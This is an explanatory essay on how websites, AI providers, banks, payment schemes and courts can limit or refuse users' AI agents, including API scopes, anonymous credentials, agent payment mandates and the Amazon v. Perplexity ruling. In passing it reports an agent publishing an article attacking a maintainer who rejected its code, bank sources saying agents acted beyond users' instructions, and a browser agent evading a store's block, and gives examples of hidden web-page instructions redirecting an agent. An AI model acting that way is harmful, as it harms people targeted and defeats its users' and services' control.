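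Since 15 January 2026, Meta's terms for WhatsApp business customers have barred AI companies from using the service to offer general-purpose assistants, which shut out OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026). Companies may still use AI to answer their own customers, according to 9to5Mac. The ban led to competition cases. By October, Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* listed separate charges for AI providers, so Meta now seems to admit at least some of them for a fee.

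These terms apply to companies on WhatsApp's business service, so they don't cover the woman in Leeds, who messages her own agent from a personal account. To stop her, WhatsApp would have to notice that software was answering and then close an account she also uses to talk to her family.

### What happened to agents' accounts in 2026

The best-known bans of OpenClaw users came from AI companies. In February 2026, Google and Anthropic closed the AI accounts of people who had connected OpenClaw to flat-rate plans, often without warning, according to PCWorld's *What's behind the OpenClaw ban wave* (2026). These users lost access to a hosted model, which a fully local agent would not need. PCWorld also reported that a user could get around the ban by opening a new account.

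In a more severe case, DeepakNess (2026), a blogger who followed the bans, linked to a post by someone who said that Google had closed his entire Google account after he connected his Gmail to OpenClaw, even though he had not used Google's models through the agent. This is one person's report, passed on second-hand, and Google began restoring restricted accounts a few days later. But such a ban would hurt an ordinary user badly, because one login often covers years of email, documents and photographs, while a spammer only has to buy a new account. Closing accounts therefore mainly deters people with a lot to lose, who are rarely the ones causing the harm.

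An agent refused by one service can still act through another. In February 2026 an agent with its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib had no control over what the agent published elsewhere. Only the company hosting the article could have blocked it, and a rate limit would not have helped because it was a single post.

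### API keys: scopes, spending caps and revocation

An API's owner expects only programs to use it and gives each customer a key, a long random string that the customer's program sends with every request. The server uses the key to identify the customer's account, count its requests and charge for them.

Many services let the customer limit what a key can do through permissions called scopes. *Entries for 2026* (2026), a programmer's online notes, lists the scopes its author gives an agent on GitHub. The agent can change code, merge changes into the main version and set the passwords that automated jobs use. It can read the rules that protect the code but not edit them. GitHub checks the scopes on its own servers, so the agent can't exceed them even if it follows an instruction hidden in a web page. GitHub offers no API for creating such keys, so a person has to make each one by hand.

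The protection depends on the owner's choices, and the scopes in this example are broad. It also disappears if the agent can use a browser in which its owner is logged in, because the agent can then do nearly everything she can. This makes such an agent much harder to contain than one that works through keys.

A spending cap can stop a malfunctioning agent that stays within the rate limit. Suppose a service charges five cents per text message and accepts one request a second. An agent stuck in a loop overnight could send 28,800 messages in eight hours and run up a $1,440 bill. With a $50 spending cap, the service would stop after 1,000 messages. The owner sets the cap to limit her own bill, but it also protects the people who would have received the other 27,800 messages.

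Charging for each action also limits people who hold many accounts, because the price per message is the same however many accounts they use. Meta has charged businesses on WhatsApp per message for replies to customers since 1 October 2026, and X has moved its API to pay-per-use pricing. Both companies probably did this to make money, but it also makes spam more expensive.

The owner or the service can also revoke a key. The server then refuses the next request that uses it, while the owner's other programs keep working with their own keys. Some services issue temporary passes that their servers accept without checking a central list, so a revoked pass keeps working until it expires, usually within hours. For a fully local agent, revocation is the closest thing outsiders have to an off switch. But each service can revoke only its own keys, so if an agent uses ten services, somebody has to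 revoke ten keys, and the services have no routine way to tell each other to do so.

### The rate limit trilemma and anonymous credentials

Limits that depend on accounts reduce privacy, because the service learns what each customer does. Cloudflare describes the problem as a trilemma, in which a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

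The open web is decentralised and anonymous. Anyone can build a browser and visit a site without giving a name, so a blocked visitor can come back as a new one. Logins keep the web decentralised and make visitors accountable, but they remove anonymity, and a "Log in with" button also lets a third company see which sites a person uses. A system that was both anonymous and accountable would probably need a central body to make and enforce rules. According to Cloudflare, no widely used system offers both anonymity and accountability to the same party.

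Cloudflare expects sites to move towards requiring logins if nothing changes, and there are signs of this. In August 2026 Reddit restricted what people can see without logging in (Hutchinson 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*).

Anonymous credentials, which show that a visitor is within a limit without identifying her, try to ease the trilemma. The version already in wide use is Privacy Pass, an IETF standard. An issuer checks something about the visitor, for example that she has solved a puzzle, and gives her tokens that she can spend at other sites. The issuer signs each token without seeing it, so it can't recognise the token later. One way to do this uses RSA, an older signature scheme than the Ed25519 of Web Bot Auth. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The three are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power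 d, keeping only the remainder after division by n, gives back the original number. In simplified form it goes like this:

1. The visitor's browser makes up a random token and computes its hash, h.
2. It picks another random number, r, and sends the issuer b = h × r^e.
3. The issuer signs this by computing b^d, which equals h^d × r, and sends it back.
4. The browser divides by r and is left with s = h^d, a valid signature on the token.
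5. At a website, the browser presents the token and s. The site checks that s^e = h and that nobody has spent the token before.

The issuer has only seen b, and r makes b look like any other random number. The issuer and the website can't tell from the token which visitor received it, even if they compare their records. They might still recognise her by her internet address or cookies, which the token doesn't hide.

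A site can limit requests without accounts by requiring one token per request from an issuer that gives each person 100 tokens a day. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide people's internet addresses. It points out that if somebody starts misbehaving after the second token, nobody can cancel the other 98, and that a site can't tell the issuer that troublemakers keep using its tokens, which makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

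Cloudflare is helping to develop two replacements. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials, a visitor contacts the issuer once and can then make a fixed number of requests to a site, which the site can't link to each other. Anonymous Credit Tokens let a customer prove that she has a good record with a service without revealing which customer she is. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, applies the first method to agents. If a company vouches for many agents, a site could limit each one separately without learning which is which. But sites could not keep lists of allowed or banned agents, or audit what a particular agent had done, so the scheme provides only part of the accountability in the trilemma.

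This may still be the most promising arrangement for a fully local agent. Nobody can vouch for how the Leeds agent will behave, but an issuer could confirm that its owner is one person with one allowance. The airline could then limit her agent to, say, ten requests a minute, and she would not have to send her browsing through a company that signs requests for her.

The value of the credential would depend on what the issuer checks. If a rented phone number is enough, a spammer can get a thousand credentials by renting a thousand numbers, and is back to paying per account. A stricter check, such as accepting only devices from approved manufacturers, would make credentials scarcer but would also exclude people with old or unusual devices. Cloudflare says developers should stop building the system if such a check becomes the only workable one.

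## Banks and payment networks

After a ban, a bank account is harder to replace than an email account because banks have to check each customer's identity. Banks also keep the account ledgers, so if any counterparty service can reliably stop a fully local agent, a bank should be able to.

### A transfer from login to settlement

Suppose the woman in Leeds has a £640 invoice from a roofer and tells her agent to pay it by bank transfer. She doesn't know that a fraudster has got into the roofer's email and replaced the account number on the invoice with his own. The agent opens her bank's website in the Chrome browser she normally uses.

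When a customer logs in, British rules require the bank to check two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a device she owns, though once it has checked the second, it can skip it for a while. Chrome can fill in the password. If the bank texts a code and she reads her texts on the same computer, the agent can read the code too. It can't supply her fingerprint, but she may log in herself and let the agent take over. A refusal at this point causes the least disruption because no money has moved.

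The bank also compares the browser and internet address with those she has used before. This catches a thief who enters her password on an unfamiliar computer. Her agent runs on her own laptop and broadband, so it passes this check.

The agent now enters the roofer's name and the fraudster's account number. British banks check whether the name matches the account, so the bank should warn that it doesn't. The warning appears on the page the agent is reading, and whether the agent reports it or clicks past it depends on the model.

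Because she has never paid this account before, the bank will probably ask for stronger proof, which the industry calls step-up authentication. Her phone shows the amount and the payee, and she approves with a fingerprint. Under a British and European requirement called dynamic linking, her approval holds only for that amount and that payee, so an agent can't use her approval of £640 for the roofer to send £6,400 to somebody else.

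Step-up authentication is probably the best protection against an agent that departs from its user's wishes, as long as the user approves payments on a device the agent doesn't control. It helps much less when the user and the agent share a mistake. If both wrongly believe that a roofer should be paid £640, the payment request on the user's phone will match what she expects, and she will approve it.

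Next comes transaction monitoring. The bank's software estimates how likely it is that a payment is fraudulent, using such things as the size of the payment, the age of the receiving account and what the customer usually does. In simplified form, a bank that would have to bear the loss gains by stopping a payment when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of fraud, L the amount at stake and c the cost of bothering an honest customer. If a needless check costs the bank £8 in staff time and annoyance, it should question a £640 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds 1.25%. For a £20 payment the threshold is 40%, so a malfunctioning agent that makes many small payments would get further than one that makes a single large one. Banks can partly correct for this by adding up what an account has sent over a day or a week.

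As with a stolen card, the bank can make this check without knowing that an agent is involved.

If a bank's fraud software flags a payment, the bank can hold it and call the customer. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The hold is the bank's last chance to stop the money, because Faster Payments, the British system for instant transfers, delivers a payment within seconds of its release. After that, the bank can only ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever the fraudster hasn't yet moved.

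### Which payments can be undone

The Lisbon flight was charged to a card, which leaves more time to reverse the payment. The bank that issued the card approves the charge immediately, but the airline's bank usually receives the money a day or more later, and the customer can dispute the charge for months. In a chargeback, the issuing bank takes the money back through the card network from the airline's bank, which recovers it from the airline. The airline can contest the chargeback.

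| Payment | When the money moves | What can undo it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | Usually within days | Chargeback, typically for up to 120 days |
| UK Direct Debit (the payee collects) | On the due date | Refund from the payer's bank if the payee collected in error |
| US ACH debit (the payee collects) | Within a day or two | The payer's bank can return an unauthorised debit for 60 days |
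| Instant transfer, such as Faster Payments or FedNow | Seconds | Only the recipient's consent, or a freeze before he moves the money |
| Wire transfer | Usually the same day | As for an instant transfer |

Customers can generally recover money more easily when the payee collected it than when they sent it themselves. Cryptocurrency payments have no intermediary bank that could hold or return the money.

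A bank can refund a customer without reversing the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a Faster Payment, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The woman in Leeds might get her £640 back this way, but the fraudster would keep the money. It is unclear how the scheme would treat a case in which he deceived only the agent, because the rules were written for cases in which a person was deceived.

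An agent can also make a mistaken payment that isn't fraud. If a customer tells her agent to buy a plane ticket and it books the wrong Friday, a chargeback would probably fail, because the agent used her card at her request and the airline provided the ticket the agent ordered. She would depend on the airline's rules for changing a booking.

### October 2026

American bankers had been worrying about customers' agents for some time. At a conference in June, two industry leaders said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The same month, Meta launched Muse, which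 made an agent available to millions of people who would never install OpenClaw.

In October several of the largest banks shut such agents out. Their positions differ, as Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes them:

- JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts, citing a risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. It is building its own protective tools and won't let outside agents in until they are ready.
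- Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account.
- Citi doesn't allow third-party agents to log in or carry out transactions on its digital platforms. Customers can still give certain outside providers read-only access.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking third-party agents. Her sources said that major banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a login, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had telephoned call centres or had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

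Her sources also said that many banks can't tell whether the user directed an agent's activity in an account. One executive described trouble telling agents apart and knowing whether an agent had the customer's permission to be in the account. These are harder problems than the one websites face, because a bank that recognised every agent would still not know what a customer had told an agent to do.

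The evidence that agents went beyond their instructions is thin. It comes from unnamed people and includes no count of cases or description of any one case. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed any instances of "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That is consistent with the bank blocking agents as a precaution, and also with customers using agents on the platform that the bank doesn't regard as rogue. But banks struggle to recognise agents, so a bank that has seen none may still have had some. It seems safe to conclude that many customers shared their logins, but it is unknown how often an agent then did something its user hadn't wanted.

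The reports also don't distinguish agents running on a customer's machine from those hosted in a company's data centre. This matters for blocking because, in tests on decoy websites, hosted agents were much easier to recognise than local ones. A bank has more information than those websites, including years of a customer's habits, but the customers who have given agents access to their accounts are among those it knows best. So the October restrictions probably keep out hosted assistants fairly well. If the woman in Leeds's bank had similar restrictions, she would be breaking them, and the bank might never notice.

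Most banks offer authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. The customer logs in at the bank and agrees to let an outside service see her balance and transactions. The bank gives the service a token that lets it read this information but not make payments, and the service never learns her password. Banks already do this for budgeting programs such as Quicken.

When a customer gives an agent read-only access, the bank's server enforces that limit whatever the model does, though the agent could still pass her statements to a stranger. The limit doesn't apply to an agent using her logged-in browser, and the fingerprint check on her phone may be the only thing that stops it from making a payment. Bank of America requires a human to approve money leaving an account. This rule is therefore more useful against local agents than any ban on agent logins, because the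 bank can apply it to every customer without identifying an agent.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents away from deposits. Apollo's chief economist warned that assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, when American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' earnings. A bank that says it blocks agents to protect customers may be right about the fraud, but it would also benefit from stopping transfers that those customers want.

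### What banks and regulators have done since

Since October, banks have turned to the question of who pays for an agent's mistakes. Major American banks are warning customers that they could be financially responsible, according to *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026). The only source that names the banks is a marketing blog post, *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which lists Citi, PNC and Citizens.

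In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a customer loses to an unauthorised transfer, often to $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days. But if she gave someone the means of access to her account, transfers that person makes generally don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that sharing a password therefore shifts the loss to her. The rule's drafters had in mind something like a nephew using her bank card. Courts will have to settle whether software counts as a "person" to whom she gave the card, and financial lawyers already expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

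Regulation E also gives debit card users fewer grounds for dispute than credit card users have. Americans can dispute a credit card payment if the seller didn't deliver the goods as agreed. For debit cards, federal law covers transfers that were unauthorised or wrong in amount, and leaves disputes about the goods to the card network's rules. A panel at a conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed this difference in November. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the difficulty for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

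At the same event, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give Meta or OpenAI a good reason to build careful agents. But a fully local agent has no provider to bear the loss, except perhaps the volunteers who wrote the agent loop or the company that published the weights, and neither can see or control what a particular copy does. The loss would then fall on the customer or her bank.

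Making customers liable has some use as a control because it discourages careful people from giving an agent their login, and the bank doesn't have to detect anything. It has no effect on a thief who sends an agent into someone else's account.

Regulators have done little about customers' AI agents so far. In April the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised their guidance on the models banks use. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled with the US government's new term for AI, announced a framework for examiners. The framework covers banks' own uses of AI, including payments and fraud detection. Morrison Foerster's *OCC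 Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Judging by their titles, none of the bulletins listed in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) up to 2 December concerns customers' agents.

Officials have shown more interest in private than in public. According to Albu, they welcomed the October restrictions and thought the law might need to spell out how a customer authorises an autonomous system. They may be less supportive of the banks' liability terms. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents are unfair.

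### Payment credentials made for agents

Some payment companies want to give agents their own credentials so that customers no longer have to share a login. These credentials build on card tokens, which phone wallets already use. The card network replaces the card number with a token that works only under certain conditions, such as on one phone. A thief can't use a stolen token elsewhere, and the bank can cancel it without replacing the card.

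Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, ties a payment token to one agent. Mastercard must register and verify the agent first. The customer then approves the agent and sets what it may buy, and the bank can see that an agent made the purchase.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals mainly with what the shop sees. The agent signs its requests to the shop with a key that Visa has on file, using the same technique as Web Bot Auth. The signature indicates whether the agent is only browsing or is about to pay. The customer enrols her card with the agent's maker, confirms with a passkey and can set limits there, but she doesn't sign the agent's requests to the shop.

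The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, goes furthest in recording what the customer wanted. She digitally signs a document called a "mandate". If she is present at the purchase, she signs a basket the shop has prepared with the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs her conditions in advance.

For the Lisbon trip, the mandate might allow a direct flight on Friday for at most £180 and expire at six this evening. The agent finds one for £164 and presents the mandate with the airline's basket. The airline, the company that holds her card details and the bank can each check that the two match. If a hidden instruction on a web page made the agent choose a £900 ticket, the basket would not match the mandate. But it would match if the instruction made the agent buy the £164 ticket in a stranger's name, unless she had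 named the passenger in the mandate. A mandate protects her only as far as she spells out what she wants, and agents appeal to people partly because they don't have to spell everything out.

All three leave losses mostly to the existing rules. When a thief uses a stolen card online, the shop usually bears the loss, but the bank usually bears it if it had confirmed the customer's identity. AP2 adds evidence. A customer who signed the basket can hardly deny the purchase, and if the agent bought outside her conditions, the record shows that too. The bank in the November panel's account lacked such a record. AP2 does not specify whether the agent's maker, the shop or the bank should pay when the agent breaks the customer's conditions.

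Cloudflare also offers wallets to AI agents deployed on its platform. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) describes a service that gives these agents a stable identity and lets them buy things within limits their creators set.

| Credential | What the customer does | What limits the agent | Open to a fully local agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Approves one agent | Token tied to that agent and her permissions | Not without registration by Mastercard |
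| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Enrols her card and confirms with a passkey | Limits set with the agent's maker | Not without approval by Visa |
| AP2 | Signs a basket, or conditions in advance | Whatever she signed | In principle |
| Cloudflare Wallets | Sets limits for an agent she deploys | Those limits | No, the agent runs on Cloudflare |

AP2 is the only one that a fully local agent could use as it stands. Google published the specification for anyone to implement, and the customer's signing key can stay on her phone wherever the model runs. But the airline and the bank must be willing to deal with an agent they don't know, and under the specification they would begin with hand-made lists of agents they trust. The agent in Leeds is unlikely to be on such a list, for the same reason that it isn't on Cloudflare's.

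More simply, she can give the agent a virtual card number instead of her own. Many banks and payment apps issue these extra numbers, which have a spending cap and which the customer can cancel at any time. If she sets the cap at £200, the airline can charge the card like an ordinary one, but the agent can't spend more than that, whatever it reads on a web page. The cap fails if the agent can also open her banking site and raise it.

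These credentials could change which agents banks let in. Some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official route into accounts, according to Beliūnas. If official routes become common, a bank could reasonably refuse any agent that logs in with a customer's password, though it would still need to recognise that agent.

### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that payments are a strong control point comes from spam. Around 2010, much of it advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software. Spammers mostly worked on commission for "affiliate programmes", which ran the shops, took the payments and delivered the goods.

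In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the point where the spam business was easiest to interrupt. Over three months they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites, and grouped them into 45 affiliate programmes. They recorded who had registered each domain and who hosted each site. They also attempted 120 purchases, using Visa cards from an issuer that agreed to tell them which bank received each payment. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 settled, and most of the goods arrived.

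In the spam that Levchenko and colleagues studied, three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. The domains and servers were spread far more widely, and the sellers could replace them easily. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain online payments to the few banks involved, which would cut off most of the spam trade's income without anyone blocking email.

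The difference lies in what a replacement costs. A seller can carry on as long as

daily profit × days until the next closure > cost of a replacement

Suppose a shop makes $500 a day. A new $10 domain is worth buying even if someone blocks it after an hour, because the shop will have earned about $21 by then. If a new merchant account costs $10,000 in fees and lost sales, it has to last at least 20 days to cover that cost. Losing a domain every day would therefore be a nuisance to the seller, but losing a merchant account every two weeks would ruin the business.

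In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners and card networks tried to cut off payments to counterfeit pharmacies and software shops. They made test purchases from these sellers over two years. A brand owner would buy something to find out which bank took the payment, then complain to the card network. The network passed the complaint to that bank, which faced penalties if it kept serving the seller and generally closed the account.

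Sustained complaints made programmes lose their banks faster than they could find new ones, and some gave up. On a trade forum, one participant complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Other programmes adapted by screening customers more carefully to keep out test buyers, or by moving to other banks and means of payment. Complaints worked best when the brand owner kept making them, because a seller who lost one account could otherwise open another.

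For this to work, companies did not need to identify the spammers or stop the spam. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to control agents they cannot recognise. But the sellers were merchants, while most agents are buyers. A merchant who takes cards needs a bank willing to vouch for him, and in 2010 few banks would take on those sellers. The woman in Leeds pays from an ordinary account, and people like her have accounts at thousands of banks, so there is no small group of banks whose refusal would affect only harmful agents.

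The parallel is closer when someone uses an agent to make money, for example by running a romance scam or selling goods that don't exist. The scammer needs an account to receive the money, and investigators can trace it with a test payment, as they did with the pill sellers. Banks could then close his accounts whether he wrote the messages himself or used a model running on his own computer. But he has more alternatives than the spammers had, including cryptocurrency and accounts that other people lend out for a fee.

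Spam was also a steady trade, so the investigators had time to make purchases, trace the payments and complain, and the sellers had income to lose. But an agent that publishes one defamatory article or sends one passport number to a stranger may never make or receive a payment.

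## Whether the law lets a service refuse a user's agent

American banks did not need a court's permission when they blocked outside agents in October 2026. Pattison and colleagues found that a private business may generally block a program that visits its website, make it solve a puzzle or refuse its booking.

It is harder to say whether a service can sue, and whom, when an agent gets in anyway. Amazon has been fighting Perplexity over this since November 2025. In most trades, a service doesn't have to let an agent in, but lawmakers have created duties to do so in banking, and competition authorities have tried to impose one on WhatsApp.

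### The hacking law and three older cases

Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking that Congress passed in 1984. It is a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. A company suing under the part Amazon used must show that the defendant

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond the access it was allowed,
3. and thereby obtained information
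4. from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine on the internet,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The Act is a poor fit for a visitor invited by the account holder but not by the website's owner. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered such a visitor in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and it advertised itself by having messages sent to its users' friends inside Facebook. Facebook told it to stop, and Power carried on. The judges held that the users' permission had arguably been enough at first, but not once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own. They compared Power to a man who has the key to a friend's safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which may throw him out despite his friend's permission.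 They also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to open that database whatever his reason. It treated authorisation as a gate that is either up or down, and described "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

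*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. The Ninth Circuit thought the Act probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can read without logging in, and it upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. But later that year a trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and to stop scraping.

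### Amazon's suit

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own machine, much like Chrome. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and it repeated this afterwards.

Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet to announce in its User-Agent line when the agent was active, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the User-Agent line to get back in. In a letter of 31 October,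 Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued on 4 November under the CFAA and California's equivalent law.

Perplexity replied that customers' login details stayed on their own machines and that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She had indicated beforehand that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. To meet the $5,000 minimum, Amazon pointed to the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized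 by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

The judge gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a delay. The Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. It heard the appeal in June.

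### What each side argued on appeal

Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's own. Perplexity had said that the Assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper, and Perplexity's servers worked out which steps to take next. Amazon distinguished this from a browser that only displays pages, and said that Perplexity, like Power, had continued after the site's owner told it to stop. Amazon also complained of harm to its store, because the agent might not pick the best price or delivery method and security researchers had found weaknesses in it.

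Good arguments support this position. Customers' accounts hold addresses and payment details, and Amazon can't investigate a faulty agent that it mistakes for the Chrome browser. When an agent makes the same mistake in thousands of accounts, the company that designed it can correct the mistake, but the customers can't. Amazon has also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

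Perplexity argued that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's browser Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone considering Apple the shopper. It also cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision in which a trial judge held that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers by collecting data that Facebook had already sent to the user's machine.

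Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity, more out of concern about the law than about the product. The CFAA is a criminal statute, so a reading that favours Amazon would let a website's owner turn ordinary use of its site into a federal crime by sending a letter forbidding it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates over free speech, warned that this would chill journalism and research (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Reporters and academics use automated tools to study platforms, sometimes against the platforms' wishes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla and others in which it also warned of a threat to competition and the open internet (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

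The weak point in this argument is its breadth. If only the user counts as accessing the website, a company can send software into millions of accounts against the website owner's wishes without being liable under the hacking law. The groups' best reply is probably that other kinds of law, such as contract and negligence, can deal with that without making anyone a criminal.

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

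In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, three judges unanimously overturned the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026) decided the appeal on the word "accessed" and did not address the rest of the test.

He started with how Comet works. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the store. Perplexity therefore helps decide the next click, but only the customer's browser exchanges anything with Amazon. Smith quoted EFF's account of this at length.

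The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which Smith read as a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, however advanced. The remaining question was whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as its tool to gain access. Smith applied the definition of access from *Van Buren* and concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. He wrote, "It is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help. He reached the same result under the California law.

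In his view, *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the judges there assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission. *BrandTotal* was not a perfect match either, because the Assistant does more than passively collect data.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access were a crime, customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of aiding it, and he doubted that Congress wanted that.

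He found the evidence of harm weak. In his view, Amazon's claim that shoppers had a worse experience was abstract, and customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents, but Smith kept it narrow. He said the court was not establishing a new legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for negligence. He added that, on a different record, a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself would be the one gaining access. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Because the appeal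 concerned a preliminary injunction, he decided only what Amazon was likely to prove, and the case went back to the trial court.

The ruling also gives Comet no right to be on Amazon's site. In *hiQ*, the judges upheld an order requiring LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ. Amazon is under no such order, so it may keep trying to block Comet.

### Amazon turns to its contract

Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their opinion should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). On 10 September the court refused and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

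Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as resting on contract law, like the popup Amazon had just begun using to turn away Meta's agent Muse. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon's store, the accusation could matter a great deal, because Smith's conclusion depends on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

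The contract claim is also difficult because Amazon's Conditions of Use bind the customers who agreed to them, and a contract ordinarily doesn't bind outsiders. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity accepted the conditions itself or wrongly induced customers to break them. A contract claim succeeded against hiQ, but hiQ had itself entered into the agreement it broke.

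Agents that run in the cloud may be more exposed to legal claims than Comet. ChatGPT's agent visits websites through a browser on hosted servers, so OpenAI can't argue that only the user's machine communicates with the store. The judges were not asked about that arrangement.

### A user with no company behind her agent

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on Comet, so we can only infer how its reasoning applies to a fully local agent. Comet is partly local, since only the model runs elsewhere, and most people who use OpenClaw have the same setup. The company hosting their model is in roughly the same position as Perplexity, or further removed, since it often has no part in making the browser or the agent software.

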